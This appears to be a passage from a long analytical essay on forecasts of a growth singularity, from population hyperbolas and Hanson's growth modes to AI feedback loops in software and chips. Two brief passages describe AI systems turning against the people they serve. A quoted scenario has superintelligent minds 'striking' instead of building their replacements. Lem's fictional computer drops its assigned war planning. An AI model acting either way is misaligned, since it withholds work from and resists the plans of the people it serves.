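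Waiting longer would not make the date more certain relative to the time left, either. However far the process has gone, the remaining time has the same distribution when measured in units of the current average wait for an idea. If each idea produces one doubling, the average time left is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, but there is a 5% chance that it is less than 2.15 times. To have a 95% chance of completing a response that takes a year, people would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. In the example it is 4.5 months at the outset, so a year-long response would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time even if it began on the first day.

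Not knowing r causes far more uncertainty than randomness does. Li and colleagues fit an illustrative distribution to a published estimate that puts r between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90% probability. Under this distribution, the chance that r is above 1 is about 74%. If r is above 1, the median time to the singularity in the model without randomness is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The singularity is then certain, but the average time to reach it is infinite because r may be so close to 1 that the wait is enormous.

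## What long-run history says about accelerating growth

Researchers fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to historical data long before anyone applied such curves to AI. The best-known example is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

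### The population hyperbola

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be different. People communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy one another. The curve that fitted best was

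N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. With an exponent so close to 1, this is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The exact day was not meant seriously, since the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the three researchers took the trend seriously. They claimed that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have predicted the critical date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, and predicted that people would instead be "squeezed to death". They wrote that the world would have to roughly halve its birth rate to hold the population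 steady.

The table compares their formula with the actual population in the middle of each year, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population began to fall below the formula's predictions only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

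The growth rate fell below the forecast much earlier than the total population did. On the fitted curve, the rate rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in 1977 and 4% in 2002. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the early 1960s, a date that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen gives in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*. It is now about 0.8%. By the mid-1970s the real rate was already below the curve's, but the population had started above the curve and took almost twenty more years to drop below it. This lag is probably why writers disagree about when the formula failed. Sandberg says 1970, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the late 1970s.

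The formula failed because of the demographic transition, in which people chose to have smaller families as fewer children died and as they became richer, better educated and able to get contraception. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports United Nations figures showing that women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now. The UN expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues called for, and it fell mostly through the decisions of individual families.

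The curve could not have lasted much longer anyway, because by 2020 it required the population to grow by about 15% a year, which is more than human biology allows. Sandberg describes a later model by Sergei Kapitza that keeps the accelerating growth but limits how fast people can reproduce. With that limit, the model has no singularity, and growth begins to slow around 2000.

### How much the date depends on the fit

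Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that a hyperbola describes only the period from about 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. Before 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential. It then accelerated slowly until about 1700, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled within a short time. Yakovenko attributes this change to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. If he is right, von Foerster's team fitted a single curve to two periods in which growth had different causes.

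Other fits give different dates. *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts the singularity near 2040, using a curve that closely matches population data from before 2000. In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves to population, economic output and stock-market indices, and estimated a date of 2052, give or take ten years. Their curves also oscillate faster as the date approaches, a pattern physicists have found in materials about to break. They interpreted the singularity as an abrupt change that would end the present era, and thought new inventions of the familiar kind could not prevent it because such inventions feed the growth.

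The singularity date is hard to determine because a small change in the exponent can move it by a decade without making the fit noticeably worse. In one calculation, they tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population and found best-fitting exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, respectively. Yakovenko considers all three consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter in the data.

Yakovenko's curve replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The UN's current population estimate is already higher, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The curve fits three centuries of data well but already looks doubtful as a forecast for the next few years.

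The older data are also weak. Yakovenko had to combine one set of estimates for the years before 1800, another for 1800 to 1949, and modern statistics for recent decades. Historians estimate the world's population in 3000 BCE from scattered evidence about settlements and farming, and fill the gaps with assumptions about how quickly numbers changed. A smooth curve through such figures may partly reflect those assumptions.

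Estimates of ancient economic output are even weaker than estimates of ancient population. Economists usually assume that most people lived near subsistence, then multiply an assumed income by an estimated population. Hyperbolic growth in ancient output therefore mostly reflects hyperbolic growth in the population estimates, so it is not separate evidence.

### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster's team had only a loose idea of why a larger population should grow faster. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in a paper on population over the past million years. More people have more ideas, and because everyone can use the same idea, a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast in percentage terms. Better technology produces more food, so the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, and the larger population then has still more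 ideas.

As Sandberg sets it out, the model has two equations:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

dA/dt = BLA

Y is output, A is technology and L is population, while Y₀ and B are constants. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a fixed supply of land holds back production. If output per person stays at subsistence, the equations combine to give

dL/dt = B[(1 − α)/α]L²

The growth rate of population is then proportional to its size, so population follows a hyperbola. If α is 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports 2% more people.

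Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size for most of history. This is only a modest test, because it relies on much the same uncertain estimates that first suggested hyperbolic growth.

His other test is more independent. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the inhabited world into separate parts. From largest to smallest, these were Africa, Europe and Asia together, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If the people in all five places began with similar technology, those with more land, and therefore more people, should have advanced faster. The people of Flinders Island died out thousands of years before European voyages began to reconnect these regions around 1500. By then, the other four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size.

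This evidence supports the link from people to ideas, and it does not depend on precise population totals. But it covers only five cases, and besides being larger, Eurasia had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, which could have produced a similar order.

### From population to output

World output might keep accelerating even after birth rates fall, because a richer society can spend its income on research instead of children. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks can push it up or down for long periods. The singularity date therefore varied by decades across simulated futures, with a median of 2047.

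Like Sandberg, Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. He noted that adding natural resources can turn explosive growth into a collapse. Sandberg describes an earlier model that includes resources, published by Rein Taagepera in 1979, in which the outcome of hyperbolic population growth depends on whether resources run out before societies learn to recycle them.

Roodman's model includes random shocks, so its estimate reflects uncertainty better than a single fitted date does, but the ancient data behind it are still unreliable. The best modern data show world output growth slowing from about 5% a year in the 1960s to nearer 3% since the 1990s. A random slowdown of this length is possible in Roodman's model, but it is also what one would expect if the process that drove the earlier acceleration had stopped.

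### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast on technology and evolution more than on population. In his "law of accelerating returns", each stage of an evolutionary process creates the tools for the next, so progress accelerates. A technology also attracts more money as it becomes more useful, which raises its growth rate. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but he expects another to replace it and the trend to continue.

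In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, and that the rate of major technical change was doubling every decade. He concluded from the second figure that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000 years, which hardly changes his point. The result depends much more on whether the rate of progress really doubles every decade, and on whether anyone can measure it.

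He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people could not distinguish its conversation from a human's. He put the singularity in 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

Kurzweil ruled out infinite growth but expected growth rates so extreme that people without technological enhancement would experience a rupture in history. He also described exponential growth as reaching a "knee", after which it becomes explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point. The apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. His singularity date of 2045 therefore depends on the threshold he chose, though only weakly. If computing power doubles every year, lowering the threshold a thousandfold brings the date forward by only about ten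 years.

A more serious weakness is the step from computing power to intelligence. Kurzweil expected scientists to understand in detail how every region of the brain works within two decades, and to use this knowledge to write software with human intelligence by the mid-2020s. They have not done so. AI has still advanced quickly, mainly because developers trained large neural networks on text and other data. His general expectation has held up better than his explanation of how it would happen, so its success is only limited evidence for that explanation.

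### The argument over milestones

Kurzweil charted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web to show that the acceleration is much older than computers. The chart shows how long ago each event happened and how long it took for the next one to follow. The gap between the origin of life and complex cells is two billion years, while the gap between the personal computer and the Web is only fourteen. The points lie close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic.

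Anyone who makes such a chart has to choose the events. Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points and found that they best fitted an S-shaped curve, with the present about halfway along it. He took this to mean that change is about to slow down. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that change is speeding up. According to Sandberg, Modis replied in 2006 that the data were not independent, that Kurzweil's method was faulty and that the evidence did not justify assuming acceleration in general.

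Kurzweil had already answered the worry about his choice of events. In his book, he combined fifteen lists of events, including two by Modis and others from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dates varied between lists, which made the plotted line thicker, but the trend was the same.

Using many lists reduces the effect of one compiler's preferences, but not of a bias that all the compilers share. They all lived at about the same time, and people know more about recent events and tend to find them more important. Suppose that compilers name about as many events from the past 100 years as from the 900 years before that, and as many again from the preceding 9,000. The gaps between listed events will then shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, and a chart like Kurzweil's will show a straight line even if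 the true rate of change never varied.

His own examples fit this pattern. The gap between the first life and complex cells is about half the time from the first life to today, and the gap between the personal computer and the Web is about half the time from the personal computer to 2005. If each gap is always half the time left until the present, the gaps shrink to zero at the date of the chart. Someone choosing events the same way in 1905 would have found a singularity in 1905. Technology may well have accelerated over the long run, but this chart is poor evidence of how fast, and it gives no particular support to a singularity in 2045.

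Other lists of milestones have produced very different results. Sandberg mentions a formula by Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, that puts the limit of human "mindsteps" in 2053. He also mentions a study of physics by D. J. LePoire in which progress was fastest around 1925 and has been slowing since. He warns that people who already believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to look for curves that contain one.

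### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics avoid most of the problem of choosing events. In a paper circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus used them to ask whether rapid progress in computing was about to sharply accelerate growth.

He argued that the answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. If consumers readily switch to digital goods as these get cheaper, the fastest-improving part of the economy takes up a growing share of spending and raises total growth. If firms can easily replace workers with computers and software, capital can accumulate without more workers, and growth can accelerate. If neither replacement is easy, the slow-improving parts of the economy continue to hold growth back, even if computing improves enormously.

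An economy approaching a singularity should therefore show signs such as faster growth in productivity and wages, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock. Most of Nordhaus's tests for these signs failed. In particular, productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but so slowly that any singularity would still be many decades away. He concluded in both versions that the singularity was not near.

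These tests are useful because anyone can repeat them as new statistics appear, but they may give little warning of a rapid change. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI laboratories, whose output is small compared with the world economy, and national statistics would show it only after firms elsewhere had adopted the new systems. Nordhaus's data also end before the large AI investments of the 2020s. His results are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic singularity by the late 2010s, but weaker evidence about the effects of AI that can do research.

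### Whether AI could restore the broken link

If Kremer is right about the past, growth accelerated because more people produced more ideas, which in turn led to more people. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer automatically creates extra researchers. With a steady population, Kremer's equation gives exponential growth at best.

Alexander (2019) said in the essay *1960* that slower population growth had cancelled the singularity. He argued that industrial machinery had partly made up for this slowdown, but that AI could go further by turning money into researchers. According to SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander credited most of the essay's good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

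The suggestion is reasonable if AI systems can do all the work of human scientists. A company could then turn income into research labour by buying chips and running more copies of these systems. The resulting ideas would increase output, which would pay for more chips. Research labour would grow with output, as it did in Kremer's model, but it could do so much faster. Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth is again being proposed as a hypothesis, this time about software.

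Past acceleration does not show that the software feedback loop would be strong enough to produce a singularity. Kremer's basic model assumes that ideas never get harder to find. If they do, at the rate β in the research equation from growth economics, and research effort has constant returns (λ = 1), the model can still produce a singularity. With α at 1/3, each 1% improvement in technology brings 2% more people, so β only has to be below 2. In the software loop with a fixed number of chips, each 1% improvement brings only 1% more AI labour, so β has to be below 1. Technology means something different in the two models, and the two values of β could differ. But the example shows that growth could have been explosive when people supplied the research labour and still not be explosive when software supplies it.

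The population record therefore supports the claim that growth can accelerate for a long time if it keeps producing more of whatever generates ideas. The record can't be used to date the next acceleration, because the fitted dates all depend on population rising in response to output, and that response has ended. Judging whether AI labour could replace it requires knowing how quickly AI research gets harder and how quickly money can be turned into working chips, and population estimates don't measure either.

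## Why some writers expect more than one singularity

Some writers expect technology to pass through several singularities. They call these "multiple" or "nested" singularities, but the terms have no standard definition and cover at least three ideas. One is that sudden increases in the speed of growth recur through history, so the next one need not be the last. Another is that every level of mind has its own prediction horizon, so superhuman minds may be as unable to predict their successors as people are to predict superhuman minds. A third is that technologies such as software and chip design speed each other up through coupled feedback loops.

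Some readers apply the phrase "nested singularities" to Vinge's work, but there is no sign that he used it himself. It does not appear in the titles on his own list of his nonfiction or in his posts to the 1998 debate with Hanson.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson developed the idea of successive transitions in the most detail. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes his paper as the main attempt to explore whether an even faster kind of growth could follow the present one. Hanson's paper uses the concept of growth modes, which are long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate.

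In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred early output from population. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for a sum of four exponentials. In such a sum, each part of the economy grows at its own constant rate, and a fast-growing part barely affects the total until it catches up with the rest.

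One of the four exponentials doubled every 58 years and matched no obvious historical era. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum made the change from farming to industry too abrupt. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three modes and adjustable transitions. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher value makes the transition sharper and a lower one makes it more gradual. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson explained the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

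The table gives the results of this version, with the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode.

| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | about 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times | 7.6 |
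| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 times | more than 9.2 |

Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His estimate of the date is much less definite, and could be 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode he took as a guide and how he counted doublings.

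The forecast speed also depends heavily on the choice of model. With four exponentials, the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years. Hanson (1998) had put it between one month and four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June mailing-list announcement. In the May 2000 revision of the paper, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, which became "could see" in the version that Cold Takes quotes. In the abstract of his later version, Hanson claims only that the past "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

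Hanson called these transitions singularities in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He counted farming and industry as earlier singularities, so the next would be at least the third, and perhaps the fifth if the beginnings of animal life and of human beings also qualify. He later complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the printed article opened "a bit too boldly" and that his draft had been more modest.

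The article also seems to contain a slip. Hanson wrote that growth had sped up by 60 to 250 times in past transitions, so an economy doubling every 15 years would then double in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The published range fits the 6.3-year doubling time of his earlier model.

Other lists of past singularities are looser than Hanson's. Fabius Maximus' *The next singularity will change everything* (2019) counts fire, agriculture, writing and industry. Hanson leaves out fire and writing because he thinks they did not change the long-run growth rate. His rule is clearer, but applying it requires reliable growth data. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he treats the whole forager era as a single growth mode but concedes that the data for it are "pretty poor".

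### How much a few past cases can show

The growth modes fit the data better than a hyperbola does, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two, so the exponentials were always likely to fit better. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* adds that researchers often draw a curve and leave the remaining errors unexplained. Any curve fits if its errors need no explanation, so researchers need a theory of how large the errors should be to choose between curves, and nobody has a good one for ancient output.

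Hanson had little evidence for the hunting mode. He had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, about ten thousand people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The geneticists he relied on concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth over that period. Population might have surged and collapsed many times between those dates.

A more direct problem with the industrial mode is that the world economy has not followed Hanson's preferred model towards a 6.3-year doubling time. A mailing-list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, questioned early on whether industry could double that fast, since share prices had usually taken 15 to 20 years. In the model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when the formula gives a growth rate halfway between the two, or about 5.7% a year. Actual growth has been nearer 3% since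 the 1990s.

Hanson fitted both models to data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. The four-exponential model gave 35-fold growth. His preferred model gave only 22-fold growth because it put the transition forty years too late. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows how well the models continue a transition that has already begun, which is much easier than forecasting a new growth mode.

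A harder test is what a forecaster in 1700 could have predicted from Hanson's figures for hunting and farming. If the next speed-up matched the change from hunting to farming, the new economy would double about every 3.7 years. The real figure has been about 15 years or more, but the prediction is still much closer than a forecast of continued farming growth. If farming had to last for as many doublings as hunting did, however, the new mode would take over around the year 3200, more than a thousand years too late.

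One success of this kind could easily be luck. A standard statistical calculation gives a rough estimate of the remaining uncertainty. It treats the logarithm of each speed-up as a random draw from the same bell curve and finds a range that should contain the next draw 95% of the time.

| Past speed-ups used | Present doubling time | 95% range for the next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 246 and 144 | 6.3 years | 50 minutes to 12 years |
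| 152, 246 and 144 | 6.3 years | 3 days to 8 weeks |
| 250 and 60 | 15 years | under a second to 800,000 years |
| 152, 250 and 60 | 15 years | 1 day to 4 years |

The third row uses the two economic transitions and the doubling time people have observed, and its range is useless. Only the second row comes close to Hanson's precision. It relies on the 6.3-year doubling time and on the growth of animal brains as an extra case, although brain size is not economic output. The calculation also assumes that the next transition belongs with the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute. The pattern may still be real, but a forecast of weeks needs support from an argument about how the economy would grow that fast.

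### What might follow the age of em

Hanson (2016) makes such an argument in *The Age of Em*. He expects the next era to begin with brain emulations, or "ems", that can do the same work as the people they copy. Because factories could make ems as quickly as other equipment, the economy could double about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson thinks today's factories could duplicate their own mass in a few weeks. This estimate agrees with his extrapolation but doesn't depend on it.

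The case for a further transition is weaker. Hanson suggests that the em economy might double ten times within a year or two. Since earlier modes ended after a similar number of doublings, the world "could plausibly be ready to change yet again", perhaps to an era in which the economy doubles in hours. This step is based entirely on the historical pattern, without support from any estimate of factory speed. Hanson calls these predictions "fantastic" and notes that he drew them from only a few data points. When MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* asked him about the period after the ems, he answered "I know not what".

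In his Overcoming Bias post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson observes that a pair of inventions in calculation and communication appeared around the middle of each past era. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed computers and electronic communication. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but the next era would be hard to imagine without them. Ems (brain emulations) might similarly prepare the way for the era after theirs by inventing a language for describing brain states, or better markets for combining their beliefs. Hanson describes this as a weak inference from three cases.

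The eras of steady growth would together produce a finite-time singularity if such transitions never stopped. If each era lasted ten doublings and grew a hundred times faster than the one before, an era with a monthly doubling time would last ten months, the next about three days and the one after that about 44 minutes. All the eras after the ten-month one would together take slightly more than three days, and output would pass every finite level within that time. A series of exponentials can therefore approximate a hyperbola over the long run, even though the growth rate is constant within each era. Hanson thinks an infinite series is unreasonable and expects physical limits to end it. In his 2000 revision he estimated that even an economy doubling every two years would probably reach those limits within a few decades.

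This scenario doesn't require a higher kind of mind, because ems would be copies of human minds. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a person, so an era of a year or two would seem to it to last for millennia, and a monthly doubling of the economy would seem to take more than 80 years. A transition that looked sudden to people could therefore look distant and gradual to the ems living through it. The order of events is also uncertain. Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability, but by December 2026 trained neural networks had advanced a long way and nobody had emulated a human brain.

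Other writers have linked successive singularities to particular technologies. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, Michael Nielsen suggested at the 2009 Singularity Summit that two singularities might come in quick succession. Digital computers would drive the first, and AI systems running on them would design the quantum computers that drove the second. In the 1998 debate, recorded by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky had also expected "several sharp spikes" from nanotechnology, quantum computing and self-improving software.

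Nielsen's suggestion is easy to follow as a sequence of inventions, but it is less clear that the second would count as a singularity. Quantum computers promise enormous gains on certain problems, such as simulating molecules and factoring large numbers, but on many others the known gains are modest or absent. A second singularity would require those particular problems to be what was holding back progress after the first. The digital AIs would also have to want to create their quantum replacements. The blog post discusses whether they would, and suggests that a "strike" by superintelligent minds might end the series. It also describes a scenario in which several singularities happen at once, with some countries enhancing people genetically while others build AI, because their laws and cultures favour different routes.

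### Small curves inside larger ones

"Nested" has a more literal meaning in models that build a large growth curve out of smaller ones. The small curves are usually logistic, or S-shaped. In Sandberg's notation, knowledge X then follows

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

Here r is a constant that sets how fast knowledge grows, and K is the most that anyone can know. Growth is almost exponential at first, is fastest when X reaches half of K, and then slows. When one technology or field approaches its limit, another can take over, much as Kurzweil expected of computing methods.

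The physicist D. J. LePoire applied this idea to his own subject. He sorted discoveries into fields such as optics and quantum mechanics, and plotted the share of each field's discoveries made by each date. The plots were roughly S-shaped. He then treated some of the fields as stages in the development of physics as a whole, and used their midpoints to fit one large S-curve, which was steepest around 1925. He later extended the scheme of nested logistic transitions to the history of life and civilisation.

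A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential, a hyperbola or one large S-curve, depending on how quickly each follows the last and how much higher it reaches. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, whom Sandberg also discusses, found that power, speed and other measures of technology had grown faster than exponentially through a succession of logistic curves. In their account the transitions keep getting closer together, while in LePoire's they get closer together until around the middle of the large curve and then spread out again. The two patterns are hard to tell apart near the middle, and counting the transitions so far won't settle which is right. Robert Aunger, who studied changes in how systems use energy, found that the gaps between transitions had shrunk over most of history but that the length of the transitions had levelled off in the last century. He thought this ruled out a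 technological singularity.

A 2007 model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues comes closest to a true series of mathematical singularities. They found that wealth and invention grow faster than a city's population. If X is the city's size, their growth equation is

dX/dt = (Y₀/E)X^β − (R/E)X

The first term is the growth that the city's resources would allow, and the second is the reduction in growth due to maintenance. Y₀ sets the supply of resources, E is the resources needed to add to the city, and R is the resources needed for upkeep. When β is above 1 and the city starts large enough, its size approaches infinity at a finite date. In practice resources run short first, and the city would stagnate and collapse unless an innovation raised the limit and started a new cycle.

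The time available in each cycle is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the size at the start of the cycle. If β is 1.2, a city that starts a cycle 32 times as large as before has half as long to find its next innovation. Repeated cycles of this kind would fit into a finite time, so even a city that escaped each singularity would approach another at the end of the series. The model gives a good reason why transitions might speed up, but it depends on people finding innovations faster and faster, and it does not explain how they would do so.

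### A prediction horizon at every level

The claim about levels of mind extends Vinge's argument that people cannot usefully predict events shaped by far more capable minds. If the gap in ability causes this limit, those minds should face it too when they create something as far beyond themselves. The same would be true of each generation of successors, as long as there was a higher level to reach. Vinge accepted part of this in 1998, when he agreed that people who became superhuman would see a horizon ahead of them.

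Michael Lorrey went further in the same debate, arguing that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" because people who grow more intelligent can also imagine more of what lies ahead. He drew a chart in which greater foresight exactly offsets faster progress, but gave no reason why the two should match.

Suppose any mind can usefully forecast technology three doublings ahead. If technology doubles every two years, the forecast horizon is six years away. If it doubles every month, the horizon is three months away. A mind that had also become 24 times faster would experience those three months as six years, so the horizon would seem as far away as before. To an unenhanced person, it would be 24 times closer. Lorrey may therefore be right about minds that keep up with technology, and Vinge about those that don't.

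The idea has a longer history in fiction. In *Golem XIV*, which Stanisław Lem published in full in 1981, the American military builds a computer to plan wars, but it loses interest in strategy and lectures scientists instead. It tells them that "zones of silence" separate levels of intelligence. To reach the next level, a mind has to rebuild itself without knowing what that level is like or whether it will survive. Another machine, Honest Annie, has reached a higher level than Golem and does not speak to people. Golem eventually falls silent too, and nobody can tell whether it has moved up a level or perished.

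Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) assigns the levels to regions of the galaxy, with laws of physics that change with distance from the centre. Intelligence fails near the core, Earth lies in a region where nothing travels faster than light, and the regions further out allow faster ships and cleverer machines. Godlike minds called Powers live at the outer edge. The novel is probably the best match for the phrase "nested singularities", but it doesn't quite contain the regress, because physics limits the lower civilisations and better foresight would not remove that limit. Damien Sullivan pointed out in 1998 that the lower regions cannot make some products of the higher ones even when they understand them. He compared them to countries that may understand the goods rich countries make but lack the institutions to produce them.

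These stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it. Yudkowsky argued for it in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He described intelligence partly in terms of the concepts a mind can use as basic units. A person has to assemble a difficult idea from many simpler ones. A higher mind might perceive that idea all at once, as people take in a picture, and use it to build ideas that no person could assemble. He called this step a "perceptual transcend". Since the new mind would have difficult ideas of its own, the same step could happen again.

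This is a possible mechanism for the levels, but he did not show that the steps exist or that the series continues. Experts already do something similar on a small scale. A chess master sees a familiar formation as one unit where a beginner sees separate pieces. But the master can explain it, and a beginner can learn it with practice.

### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, denies that there are higher levels of understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. He starts from the universality of computers, meaning that a simple general-purpose computer can run any program that a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, so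 a mind either has it or lacks it. A superhuman mind could think faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers and other aids.

Hanson had made a related point to Vinge about general and narrow systems. Deutsch's version is stronger. If it is correct, the levels in Lem's story cannot differ in kind. The only such boundary would lie between animals and people, and people have already crossed it. Nielsen's quantum singularity would not create another boundary, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly.

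An obvious objection is that what people can understand in principle may be beyond them in practice. Suppose that a superhuman mind performs 10^15 simple operations a second. A person working by hand at one operation a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its thought, and might carry out each step correctly without understanding the purpose of the whole calculation. Computers could do the steps much faster, but people would still have to understand the result. Deutsch would answer that people could look for a shorter explanation instead of tracing every step. They often do, but a short explanation may not exist, or they may not find it before the events they want to predict.

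His claim about explanation is also less secure than the one about computation. Mathematicians have proved that simple machines can imitate complicated ones, but nobody has proved that a mind able to explain some things can explain everything. People's success in science supports the claim, but they could not easily recognise an explanation that was beyond them, so they would find little evidence against the claim even if it were false.

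Practical limits are enough to prevent forecasting, because a level that differed from the one below only in speed and memory might still act before the slower minds had worked out what it would do. This weaker form of the regress survives Deutsch's objection, but it needs a large gap at every step. If minds approach a ceiling, as Ord expects, the gaps shrink and the most capable minds have nothing far above them to fear. Draughts already has a known ceiling. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no future program can beat one that plays perfectly.

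## Feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production

The third idea behind "nested singularities" is coupled feedback loops. AI depends on both software and chips, and it might learn to improve both. The idea doesn't require a series of ever higher minds. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide the feedback process into three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

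### The three loops

In the software loop, AI systems do the research and engineering that people now do at AI laboratories. They improve training algorithms, create training data and find better ways to use trained models. This produces a more capable system, which does the next round of research on the same chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Changes made after the main training run take much less time.

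In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work that leads to better chips. People now do this work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. Existing factories then produce faster chips, which developers use to train and run better AI. Each cycle takes many months because factories have to adopt the new technology and then make enough chips to make a difference.

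In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots mine raw materials and build and operate the factories that make more chips. The extra chips support more and better AI, which designs better robots. This loop is the slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Forethought measures the output of all three in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power. The table gives the essay's estimates of how far each loop could go before approaching physical limits.

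| Loop | Possible increase in effective compute | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | A factor of 10^5 to learn as efficiently as a person, and perhaps 10^7 beyond that |
| Chip technology | 10^6 | A factor of 100 with present kinds of chips, and the rest by approaching the minimum energy that physics allows for ordinary computing |
| Chip production | 10^5 | The energy available on Earth; capturing all the sun's energy would add a factor of 10^9 |

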